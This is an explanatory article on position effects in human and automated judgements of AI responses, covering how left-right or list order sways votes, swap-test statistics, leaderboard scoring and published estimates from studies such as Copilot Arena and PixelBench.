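# Position Effects in How People Rank Multiple AI Responses

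## What is a position effect in judging AI responses?

Much of what people know about which AI model is better comes from raters who read two or more answers to the same request and choose between them. A position effect is a change in a rater's judgement caused by moving an answer to another place on the screen or in a sequence, with everything else unchanged. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, sees two answers side by side, and picks the left one. If the answers had been swapped, she would have picked the other one because it would then have been on the left. Her choice is recorded as a win for one model, even though it was determined by the answer's position.

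In this field, a rater is anyone who judges responses, such as a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user who votes. A response is one output of a model, whether text, code, speech or an image, and its slot is its position, such as left or right, first or fifth. Many papers use the term "position bias", which *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI models that grade speech, defines as a systematic preference that depends on the order of presentation instead of quality. "Position effect" is more cautious because it leaves open whether the rater made a mistake.

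In symbols, write Y(r, s) for the outcome that response r gets in slot s. The outcome can be a score, a rank or a probability of winning. The effect of moving r from slot t to slot s is

Δ = Y(r, s) − Y(r, t)

If a response wins 56% of its comparisons when shown on the left and 48% when shown on the right, against the same rival and with similar raters, the position effect is 8 percentage points. The response is the same in both positions, so its quality cannot explain the difference, and a good response and a poor one can have the same position effect.

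In a pair, moving one response also moves the other, so "everything else unchanged" means that the request, the wording of both responses, the labels and the rater stay the same. In a list of five, moving the last response to the top pushes the other four down, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the top slot has to average over the possible orders of the other four.

There is also a practical obstacle, because nobody can observe both terms cleanly in one person. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on judging machine translation, leaves human raters out of its position test because a person who sees the same pair again in reverse order may remember the sentences or the earlier verdict. Researchers therefore mostly estimate an average over many raters, which can hide position effects in individuals. If half the raters lean left and half lean right, Δ averages to zero while many single votes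 still depend on the slot. In the human judgements behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), with the order randomised, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. This is evidence against a sizeable average lean in those data, but it doesn't rule out individual leans that cancel out.

Asking the raters is unlikely to settle the matter either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In Wu's own experiment, fifty people each chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of 200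 such swaps and often justified the choice they had not made.

### Three judging tasks

The simplest task is to rate one response alone, usually on a short numerical scale. The response isn't shown beside another, but it still has a place in the rater's session, and the one before it can influence the rating (researchers call this carryover). The order of the answer options can also matter. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), a study of an online labour market, reports that when raters chose among six verbal options in random order, they picked the first option 25.2% of the time and each of the other five between 13.9% and 17.3% of the time. An even spread would have been about 16.7%. Some raters perhaps never read the list, and others may have stopped at the first option that roughly fitted. Strictly, this effect comes from the position of the answer option, so it can occur even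 when only one item is being rated.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two responses, often with the option of a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a public voting site for AI models, uses this format because asking people which of two answers is better is easier than holding many different people to one grading standard. Pairwise comparison can also reveal differences that a coarse scale misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with both scores and pairwise preferences, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score. This sensitivity also has a drawback, because the closer two responses are in quality, the more easily something irrelevant can tip the choice.

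In listwise ranking, a rater orders three or more responses from best to worst. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four replies, two from AI models and two from Reddit users, to each of 50 real posts from people seeking advice. The same experts also scored each reply separately. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, so researchers can count how often one source ranks above another, as this study did. Position is much harder to control in a long list because there are more possible orders. Two responses can be ordered in only two ways, but four can be ordered in 24 and five in 120.

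### Order in space and order in time

Slots can differ in place, in time or in both. In the tasting study *Characterization of key volatile compounds in meat-based broths*, 78 consumers judged each broth before the next arrived, at five-minute intervals, so the slots differed only in time. In *Sensory Quality of Macadamia Nut Butter*, panelists received all the samples at once with instructions to taste them from left to right, so a sample's place on the table also determined when each panelist tasted it.

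Reading answers on a screen is more like tasting the nut butter. Even when two answers appear side by side, a person reads one at a time, and someone who starts on the left reads the left answer first. Unlike the tasters, she isn't told what order to follow, and she can reread. Raters have less freedom with speech clips, because they have to hear one before the other. The terms "primacy" and "recency", for effects that favour the earliest and latest slots, refer to order in time. Researchers also use them for layouts where they can only guess the order in which people read.

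### Other influences on the same vote

Several other features of a display also affect votes for reasons besides quality. We can distinguish them from position by asking what happens to each feature when the two responses swap places.

A response keeps its length and formatting when it changes position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard built on users' votes, found that a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (a token is a word or part of one). When the company adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. LMArena (now Arena), the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, also found that its ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting. These effects are large, but a preference for longer responses adds nothing to Δ unless its strength depends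 on the slot.

Loading speed is also a property of the response, though it is harder to separate from order. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people an AI assistant that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those with the 2-second delay rated its output less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Scale AI also saw a preference for slower responses in its votes, and suspects that users take a wait as a sign of deeper thought. If one of two responses on screen appears well before the other, the rater may read it first whichever side it is on, in which case we can't infer the reading order from the layout.

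Labels are harder to separate from position, because an interface can attach them to the slot. If the left response is always "A" or "Response 1", a preference for the left and a preference for the label produce identical data. Even meaningless letters can affect choices. *The taste test and confounding variables* describes a 1983 experiment by Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks in which sixty people tasted the same cola from two cups, one marked L and one marked S. They overwhelmingly reported that S tasted better. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary the labels independently of the slots. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) did this in a test of AI models' choices, using four arbitrary labels in changing orders. One version of Cohere's Command model picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, though it picked the first option only ten times. Grok 3 picked the first option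 all 50 times, whatever its label. The food panels avoided the problem by using random three-digit codes.

Labels showing who or what wrote a response can also affect people's choices. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a literary style, one from a published book and the other from GPT-4. With accurate labels, people chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI passage was presented as human work, they chose it 61.5% of the time. The left–right order was random throughout, so position cannot explain the gap of nearly 14 points. Voting sites guard against this labelling effect by hiding the models' identities. Arena's official rankings count only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*.

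### From votes to leaderboards and training data

On Arena, a user types a request and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for one of them or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the names and stores the result. For the simplest ranking, the example code in LMArena's *arena rank*, the software behind its leaderboards, reads only three columns: the two models and the winner. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

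The Bradley–Terry model turns those rows into scores. It gives each AI model i a single strength, βᵢ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

With equal strengths, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 gives a win probability of about 60%. Gaps add up, so if i is 0.4 ahead of j and j is 0.4 ahead of k, i should beat k about 69% of the time. The software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It also calculates a margin of error for each strength, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lead over it exceeds those margins.

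Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a strength gap of 0.4 is about 70 points. Gaps near the top can be small. In September 2025, Scale AI rated GPT-5 Chat at 1112.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1093.6. On the usual Elo convention, that 19-point lead means GPT-5 Chat would win about 53 of 100 comparisons between the two.

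Developers also use this kind of vote to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect pairwise choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second AI model that assigns each response a score. They typically use the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the scores of two responses in place of the strengths of two models. They then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that distortions in the original choices persist through both stages, and cites earlier work in which optimisation amplified flaws in the reward. The paper is about changes in a rater's state during the work, but votes influenced by position enter training in the same way.

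The harm from a position effect probably depends on which votes it changes. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy by just 0.9 points, which a routine check could easily miss. Reversing the 30% of pairs where the two responses scored closest together nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Position is also likely to matter most in close pairs. *AudioJudge* found that pattern in an automated judge, and if human raters behave the same way, even a modest position effect would mostly affect the labels that training depends on most.

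### What a fixed order does to the count

Suppose two models, X and Y, are equally good, and raters choose the left response 54% of the time when nothing else separates the two. (The 54% is illustrative; real preferences for one side vary, and some are close to zero.) A careless study puts X on the left in all 1,000 comparisons.

| Arrangement | X wins | Y wins | Estimated strength gap |
|---|---|---|---|
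| X always on the left | 540 | 460 | 0.16 in favour of X |
| X on the left in half | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A gap of 0.16 is about 28 Elo points, more than the distance between Scale AI's top two models. The basic formula has no term for the slot, so it credits the extra wins to X, and the raters' habit looks like a difference in quality. Collecting more votes, such as 10,000 comparisons, shrinks the margin of error without correcting the estimate, which makes the wrong number look more reliable. A fixed order can also reverse a true result. If Y would win 52% of comparisons in a balanced study, a left-slot advantage of four percentage points would give X 52% instead.

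Automated judges show a similar but larger effect. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had an AI model compare video edits made by people with edits made by AI. The human edits won 55.6% of the time when the judge saw them first and 20.2% when it saw them second. A study that always put the human edits first would have found that people were ahead, but the human edits won only about 38% of the time when averaged across both orders. Repeated runs in the same order agreed closely, so repetition alone would not have exposed the problem.

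## How can a position effect be told apart from chance and real quality differences?

Suppose the left response wins 54 of 100 comparisons. The raters may favor the left position, but a fair coin also often lands heads 54 or more times in 100, and the stronger model may have been on the left more often. The count alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can use two measures to help, the first-slot share and the swap test, but both are easy to misread without a baseline.

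### The first-slot share

The first-slot share is the percentage of decided comparisons that the response in the first slot wins. If the first slot wins n₁ comparisons and the last slot wins n₂, leaving out ties, then

First-slot share = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

When every pair appears equally often in both orders, quality differences cancel out because the stronger response is in each slot equally often. The left slot's share of wins should then be 50% if position has no effect, and any excess over 50% is half the position effect Δ. In the earlier example of an 8-point effect, the left slot wins 56% of the time when it holds the response and 52% when it holds the rival, which averages to 54%.

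The share can vary widely by chance in a small study. If the true share is 50%, about 95% of studies with 100 comparisons will find a share between 40% and 60%, and with 1,000 comparisons the range is still 47% to 53%. A study needs about 1,200 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 54% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if a few raters cast most of the votes, because one person's votes aren't independent.

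### The swap test

In a swap test, raters judge the same pair in both orders. Call the responses A and B. If ties aren't allowed, there are four possible results: A wins both times, B wins both times, the first slot wins both times, or the last slot wins both times. A pair with either of the last two results is position-decided, because a different response wins in each order. If F pairs go to the first slot twice and L pairs go to the last slot twice, out of N pairs, then

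Position-decided share = (F + L) / N

The same data also give the first-slot share. A consistent pair adds one win to each slot, and a position-decided pair adds two wins to one slot, so

First-slot share = 1/2 + (F − L) / 2N

One formula adds F and L and the other subtracts them, so they can give very different impressions of the same raters. Here are three possible results for 100 pairs:

| First slot wins twice | Last slot wins twice | Position-decided share | First-slot share |
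|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 55% |

In the top row, 40 of the 100 pairs were inconsistent, but the errors favoured neither slot overall. A leaderboard might therefore still be accurate. Someone training a reward model on single votes from those pairs would still have 40 labels that would have been different if the order had been reversed.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reran studies from political science, found this kind of contrast in an AI judge. The winner changed with the order in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, but the judge leaned towards the second statement by about 3.6 points on a probability scale in the first study and had almost no lean in the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested AI judges on reading passages and student essays, reports the two measures separately. It gives how often the verdict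 stays the same after the swap, and the fraction of inconsistent pairs that went to the first text, which is F / (F + L) in the notation above.

### How much inconsistency does chance produce?

A rater who flips a coin for every comparison picks the first slot half the time in each order, so she picks it in both orders 25% of the time. She picks the last slot in both orders another 25% of the time. Half of her pairs therefore count as position-decided, although she never considered position.

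Most raters do better than a coin. Suppose a rater prefers A, but not reliably, and chooses it with probability p whichever slot it is in. For the first slot to win twice, she has to choose A when it is first and B when B is first, which has probability p(1 − p). The last slot wins twice with the same probability. The expected position-decided share from noise alone is therefore

2p(1 − p)

This comes to 18% when p is 0.9 and 32% when p is 0.8, and never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this ceiling to show that a panel of AI judges depended on order. The winner changed in 55.4% of the swapped pairs, and in 78.8% for judges from Google's Gemma family. Independent noise cannot explain either rate. The panel chose the first response 77.8% of the time, so nearly all the reversals must have gone the same way. A rate below 50% is harder to interpret,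 because noise, position or both could have produced it.

Noise alone leaves F and L equal on average, however hard or easy the pairs are. If 40 pairs are inconsistent, each should be about 20, and a split of 28 to 12 in favour of F would be fairly strong evidence of a lean towards the first slot. Without the split, a 40% position-decided share shows that the raters were inconsistent but is weak evidence of anything else.

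Allowing ties changes the rate expected by chance, as *mimeo* (2026), a study of skills for AI agents, points out. A rater who sees each pair in both orders and chooses at random among "first", "last" and "tie" will pick the same slot twice in 22% of pairs, compared with 50% if ties aren't allowed. In another 44%, she will call a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these two groups separately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, calls both groups "order-sensitive", along with pairs tied in both orders (another 11% for this rater). The random rater would therefore score 22% by the first paper's same-slot count and 78% by the second paper's count.

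The best way to measure how often verdicts change by chance is to show some pairs twice in the same order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with AI models that judge edited images. One judge reversed its verdict in 60.9% of pairs when researchers swapped the order, but in only 10.5% when they repeated the identical question, so randomness alone doesn't account for the 60.9%.

People are much noisier than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. A rater with p = 0.8 would repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the pairs kept their order on the second visit, such raters could produce a position-decided share of up to 32% in a swap test without any position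 effect. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since some changed judgements may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The sample of 75 judgements is small, but it suggests how high the baseline for human raters might be.

These raters were least reliable when their first preference was slight, repeating it 58.6% of the time, compared with 73.9% for strong preferences. *Pair Difficulty Matters* similarly found that its AI judges were inconsistent mostly on close pairs. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because p is closest to 0.5 when two responses are about equally good. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself support the common argument that position decides near-ties.

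### Why the two measures catch different effects

We can put noise and position into the same formula. Let p₁ be the probability that A wins in the first slot and p₂ the probability that it wins in the last slot, so that Δ = p₁ − p₂. If the two judgements are independent, the first slot wins twice with probability p₁(1 − p₂) and the last slot wins twice with probability p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting one from the other leaves

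(F − L) / N = p₁ − p₂ = Δ

The net tilt therefore estimates the position effect directly. Now compare reversals after a swap with reversals when the order stays the same, averaging the repeats over both orders. The algebra gives

Extra reversals after a swap = (p₁ − p₂)² = Δ²

A position effect of 8 points would add 0.08², or 0.64 of a percentage point, to the reversal rate, which would be too small to detect in an ordinary study of human raters. But the image judge's 50 extra points of reversals imply that a typical swap moved its probability of choosing a given response by about 70 points.

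Squaring keeps opposite leans from canceling out. If half the raters lean left by 30 points and half lean right by 30 points, the net tilt is zero, but each rater's squared effect is 0.09, so swaps produce 9 points more reversals than same-order repeats. Comparing swaps with same-order repeats can therefore reveal large leans that the net tilt misses, but the net tilt is much better at finding a small lean that most people share.

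### What human swap tests have found

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few swap tests on people judging AI responses. Its benchmark, CoBBLEr, was mainly about AI judges, but the researchers also recruited 75 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to test for order bias. For each of 25 questions, they drew 15 random pairs of AI answers and added the same pairs in reverse order, which made 750 comparisons from 375 distinct pairs. Three workers judged all 30 comparisons for each question, so each worker saw both orders of every pair they judged.

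For each worker, Koo and colleagues counted the pairs in which the same slot won in both orders and divided by 15. They report a human order bias of 0.20 for the worse of the two directions, meaning the average worker chose one particular slot both times for about three pairs in 15. Their simulated random rater scored 0.24 for the first slot and 0.25 for the last, close to the 25% derived above.

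The human figure, about 0.20, is slightly below what coin flips would produce in that direction. This shows that the workers weren't choosing entirely at random, but whether they favoured one slot depends on the figure for the other slot. If that figure was also close to 0.20, they favoured neither slot and ordinary noise explains the result, because workers who chose their favourite response about 72% of the time, whatever its slot, would score 0.20 in both directions. If the other figure was 0.05, the favoured slot won 57.5% of comparisons, and if it was zero, 60%. The published number is therefore consistent with anything from no position effect to a fairly large one. Reporting the worse direction also tends to exaggerate the effect, since the larger of two noisy figures will usually be above their average.

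A score below the chance level doesn't rule out position bias in the workers either. Koo and colleagues treat an AI judge as biased when it exceeds the random score, and GPT-4 stayed under it in both directions, at 0.17 for the first slot and 0.06 for the last. But those figures imply that GPT-4 chose the first slot 55.5% of the time, and with more than 5,000 pairs, that gap from 50% isn't due to chance. GPT-4 was more consistent than random choice but still favored the first slot. The paper's appendix does advise looking at both directions before drawing a conclusion.

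Two details of the design make the human result harder to interpret. A worker who recognises a reversed pair may repeat her earlier choice to be consistent, which would lower the score in both directions. The instructions told workers to open System A's answer and then System B's, so the answer in the first slot was also labelled "A" and read first. Even a clear preference for one slot would not have shown whether the slot, the label or the reading order caused it.

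Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided the memory problem by giving the two orders of each pair to different people. Their 20 graduate students were inconsistent on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. But using different people adds disagreement between them. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% in two other datasets, so about a third of pairs could come out differently because a different person judged them. They describe their measure as a combination of position bias and randomness, so the human figures shouldn't be read as position effects.

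That design doesn't compare different people who saw the same order. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) does. Crowd workers compared answers that people or AI had written from search results, and 377 pairs appeared in both orders, with five workers for each. If workers favoured one position, those who saw the same order should agree with each other more than those who saw opposite orders. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other and 0.18 with both combined. The paper concludes that its judgements were robust to order.

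That is reasonable evidence against a large shared lean, but the test could easily have missed a modest one because it also depends on Δ². With two equally good answers and a 54% preference for the first slot, two workers would agree 50.3% of the time if they saw the same order and 49.7% if they saw opposite orders. A difference that small would disappear in rounding, especially when agreement was already so low.

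### When better responses are in one slot

Everything so far assumes that each pair appears in both orders, or at least that good responses are equally likely to be in either slot. In many datasets each pair appears only once, so the first-slot share depends on how the researchers filled the slots.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' ratings averaged out to no preference. The first slot's share of the decided tasks is therefore 36.5 / 78.1, or 46.7%. With more than 7,000 decided tasks, chance would rarely move that share more than about one point from 50%, so we can rule out chance as the explanation.

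Ruling out chance still leaves two explanations, and the paper offers both. Annotators may favour the response they read later, or stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. If annotators ignored position and always recognised the better response, the results would match the dataset if Response 2 was better in 53.3% of decided tasks. The results would also match if the responses were equal in quality and annotators chose the later one 53.3% of the time. Response 2 may even have been better in more than 53.3% of decided tasks, with a lean towards Response 1 hiding part of its advantage. The 5.1-point gap is the sum of a quality difference and a position effect, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributes.

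The dataset also has separate helpfulness scores, but they don't settle whether the second response was really better more often. Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. This gap would suggest a real quality difference if the scores measured quality independently. But annotators gave the scores with both responses in view, just before stating their preference in the same task, so anything that made the second response more impressive could also have raised its score. Scores from other people who had each seen only one of the responses would be much better evidence.

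The follow-up dataset has the same ambiguity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The average over 40,476 tasks was −0.003, near zero because opposite preferences in different groups of tasks cancelled out. Coding tasks averaged −0.128, favouring Response 1, while the three other groups averaged between 0.023 and 0.042, slightly favouring Response 2.

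Wang and colleagues call the position bias low because these averages are small relative to the spread of individual ratings. The tilts are small by that measure, but they aren't necessarily due to chance. With 8,857 coding tasks, chance would typically move the average by about 0.02, and the actual tilt is six times as large. Programmers may have different reading habits from other annotators, or the stronger coding models may have appeared as Response 1 more often. The paper again mentions both annotator bias and uneven sampling as possible causes.

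Even when the order is randomised, the better response can land in one position more often in a small sample. In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models which of two Reddit comments had changed someone's mind. Reddit users wrote the comments, so the study doesn't test how people judge AI output, but the same problem arises. The persuasive comment came first in exactly half of the 200 items. Three human participants judged a random 20 of these, and the persuasive comment happened to be second in most of them. The participants were right on 65%, 40% and 75% of the items.

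Suppose the correct comment was second in 14 of the 20 items. A participant with no position preference who was right 75% of the time, wherever the correct comment appeared, would choose the second comment 12 times, or 60%. One who was right 40% of the time would choose it about nine times. 50% is therefore the wrong baseline for both participants, and the paper warns that the human choices partly reflect which answer was correct. The imbalance also affects accuracy, because someone who always picked the second comment would score 70% without reading either comment.

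### What a valid measurement needs

First, a response's slot must be unrelated to its quality. Researchers can randomise the order or show each pair in both orders, but they should also check the sample they used, as the 20 Reddit items show. If each pair appears only once, a table of how often each model filled each slot would reveal the imbalance that may explain the HelpSteer2 figures.

Showing each pair in both orders also takes fewer judgements, because each pair serves as its own control for quality. With noise like that of the returning ChatGPT users, about 400 pairs, or 800 judgements, would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point position effect from the difference between F and L. A study that showed each pair once would need the 1,200 comparisons calculated earlier. Detecting the same effect by comparing reversals with a same-order baseline would take more than 80,000 pairs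 in each group. The baseline is still worth collecting on a smaller scale, since it can reveal large individual leans that cancel out in the total.

For a fair baseline, the repeated pairs and the swapped pairs need the same kind of raters and the same delay, so that memory and disagreement affect both equally. The margin of error also has to be based on the number of pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* treats the pair as the unit of analysis because counting the two orders as separate observations would double the apparent sample. In the study by Koo and colleagues, 2,250 human judgements came from 375 pairs and 75 people, so the effective sample is much smaller than 2,250. A published result should give F, L and the number of ties separately, so that readers can calculate either measure and compare it with chance.

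## How large are position effects when people compare AI responses?

Published estimates for people judging AI output range from almost no effect to the first response winning 86% of the time. Few estimates exist. Evaluation teams often randomise the order so that no model gains an unfair advantage, and then have little reason to count wins by slot. Copilot Arena, a tool for comparing coding models, and PixelBench, a test of AI-made pixel art, both randomised the order and reported very different position effects.

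### Two code suggestions, one above the other

Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, collects votes during ordinary programming (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When a programmer pauses for half a second, the extension asks two AI models to continue the code and shows their suggestions as preview text, one above the other. Tab accepts the top suggestion and Shift-Tab accepts the bottom one. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model behind it, and the extension names the two models only afterwards.

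Several details of the design help isolate the effect of position. The extension orders the two suggestions at random, so strong and weak ones appear on top equally often. It waits for the slower model before displaying anything, so both suggestions appear at the same time. It also repeats the first line of code in the top preview, because pilot users were confused when the two previews looked different. If the suggestions are identical, it shows only one.

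Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, and 86% of those votes went to the top suggestion. Arena's early report on the extension, with 833 voters and nine models, gives 82%. Under random order, the position effect is twice the excess over 50%, so these shares imply effects of 72 and 64 percentage points. Shares this far above 50% can't be due to chance. Even if each of the 1,642 users had voted only once, the margin of error on the 86% would be about two points. But the published share pools everyone's votes, so a few heavy users could have raised or lowered it.

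Both figures come from the same tool within months of each other, so the later one isn't an independent replication. The two reports must also have counted somewhat different sets of votes, and neither explains the difference. The early report counted over 10,000 comparisons. If 82% of 10,000 votes went to the top position, adding 1,604 votes, all for the top position, would have raised the share only to about 84.5%, which is still below the later figure. The effect is very large either way, so the discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion.

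Arena also gives acceptance rates by slot for two of the models:

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 63.3 points |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 12.8% | 72.2 points |

Averaged over the two slots, Sonnet won about 55% of its comparisons and Gemini Flash about 49%. The slot mattered far more than the choice between these two models. Moving Gemini Flash from the bottom to the top raised its acceptance rate by 72 points, while replacing it with Sonnet raised the rate by less than 2 points on top and about 11 at the bottom. This comparison is approximate because the two models may not have faced the same opponents. If the developers had always put Gemini Flash on top, it would have won about 85% of its comparisons and looked like an outstanding model. The early report calls it surprising that the two models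 were nearly level on top but clearly different at the bottom, and doesn't explain why.

To check whether people were pressing Tab without reading, Chi and colleagues measured how long users took to choose. The median was 6 seconds for those who accepted the top suggestion and 9 seconds for those who accepted the bottom one, and the researchers conclude that choosing the top was not automatic. That seems right for the typical vote, since a reflex doesn't take 6 seconds. But the timing data don't show which suggestion users were reading, so some who chose the top one may have read only that one.

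They also measured how similar the two suggestions were by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, after removing comments and excluding pairs that were identical or extremely different. Users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were more alike, but users who chose the top showed no such trend. This is indirect evidence that many users who chose the top weren't comparing the two in detail.

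The 86% doesn't isolate the effect of screen position, because Tab was always the key for the top suggestion. That suggestion therefore also had the easier keystroke, and one that programmers already use in other tools. Randomizing the order separates position from the model that wrote the suggestion, but not from the key.

The other limitation is that programmers didn't have to vote. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions and recorded 11,604 votes, fewer than three per thousand suggestions. A programmer who disliked the top suggestion could keep typing without looking at the bottom one, and that rejection wouldn't be counted, because the 86% is a share of acceptances. If the same programmers had been required to choose every time, the top suggestion might have won less often, since some who ignored both would have had to read the second.

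### Twelve images in a random layout

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PixelBench*, had people rank many more responses at once and found a much smaller position effect. Twelve AI model configurations attempted 100 tasks in pixel art, the style of older video games in which an artist places each square of colour individually. Of these tasks, 75 asked for a new image from a written description and 25 asked for an edit of existing artwork. Ten raters with professional backgrounds in art, mostly in art and game design, then ranked all twelve results for every task, producing 1,000 complete rankings.

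Each rater saw a page with the twelve images as cards in two rows of six and dragged them into order, from the best at the top left to the worst at the bottom right. The page used a new random layout for every rater and task, gave the cards random labels, and stored the starting layout with the result. The median time per task was about 70 seconds.

Hong and colleagues compared where each card started with where it finished, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every pair of images and check whether the one that started ahead also finished ahead. If there are no ties, then

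τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in reversed order)

The two shares add up to 1, so the share of pairs that kept their starting order is (1 + τ) / 2. The average correlation was 0.10, so about 55% of pairs kept their starting order, compared with the 50% expected if the layout had no influence. Twelve images make 66 pairs, so this is about 36 pairs per ranking on average, instead of 33.

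Individual artists' scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, or from 51% to about 60% of pairs. An artist who ignored the layout entirely would usually score within about 0.04 of zero over 100 tasks, so the lowest score is compatible with no position effect, while the highest is far too large to be luck. The average is also too large to be luck, because chance would rarely move it by more than 0.014 over 1,000 rankings. The effect favours images that start near the front, and it was much stronger in some artists than in others.

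Hong and colleagues describe the effect as small, and it is small compared with the effect of the raters' opinions. The average correlation between two raters' rankings of the same images was 0.459, which corresponds to agreement on about 73% of pairs. Another artist's opinion of two images predicted their final order much better than their starting positions did.

Still, an effect of this size could matter if the layout never changed. If the influence is spread evenly over the twelve places, a correlation of 0.10 means that an image starting first will finish about 1.6 places higher, on average, than the same image starting last. On the human leaderboard, six of the twelve configurations have average places between 5.13 and 6.78, a range of 1.65, so a fixed layout could have changed their order. With a new layout each time, every model gets about the same advantage, and the effect mostly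 cancels out.

The dragging interface itself may have produced some of the correlation. A card that nobody moves stays roughly where it started, so if a rater can't decide between two images, or tires of sorting the weak ones, the final ranking keeps some of the original order. This counts as a position effect in the sense used here, because a different starting layout would have given a different ranking, but it doesn't show that an image looks better when it comes first.

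### A swap test with spoken reasons

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest human swap test in this literature. It compares 30 models in ten Indian languages. The judges were native speakers recruited through Karya, a company that employs people across India with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. They read a question and two answers on a smartphone, chose the first answer, the second or a tie, and then recorded a spoken justification. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each model's answers appeared first and second equally often.

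The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, nearly 2,000 by their published totals. On average across the languages, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same. They also plotted how often people chose each option and found no particular preference for either.

The consistency figure limits how large the position effect can be, because only verdicts that changed when the order was swapped can favour one slot overall. If 10% of verdicts changed and all of those favoured the first slot in both orders, the first-slot share would be 55% with no ties, or about 57% if 30% of verdicts were ties. The true figure is almost certainly closer to 50%, because some of the changes must have been noise and some would have favoured the second slot.

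This result may not generalise well. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that produced gibberish in some languages, and the study compared every model with every other, so many of the pairs can't have been difficult. The graduate students Feng and colleagues tested were much more consistent when the models differed greatly in ability. The study also used the majority of three votes, which is steadier than a single vote. But it is good evidence that ordinary people choosing between text answers don't necessarily show a position effect nearly as large as the one in Copilot Arena.

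GPT-4 judged the same pairs in this comparison and also kept more than 90% of its verdicts. Most comparisons between human and automated judges use different material for each.

### Side-by-side chat votes

Smaller studies of side-by-side text, such as *Automated Concept Discovery* and *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, mostly suggest that the average preference for one position is weak or hard to detect. The five-point preference for the second response in *HelpSteer2-Preference* may only reflect stronger models in that position.

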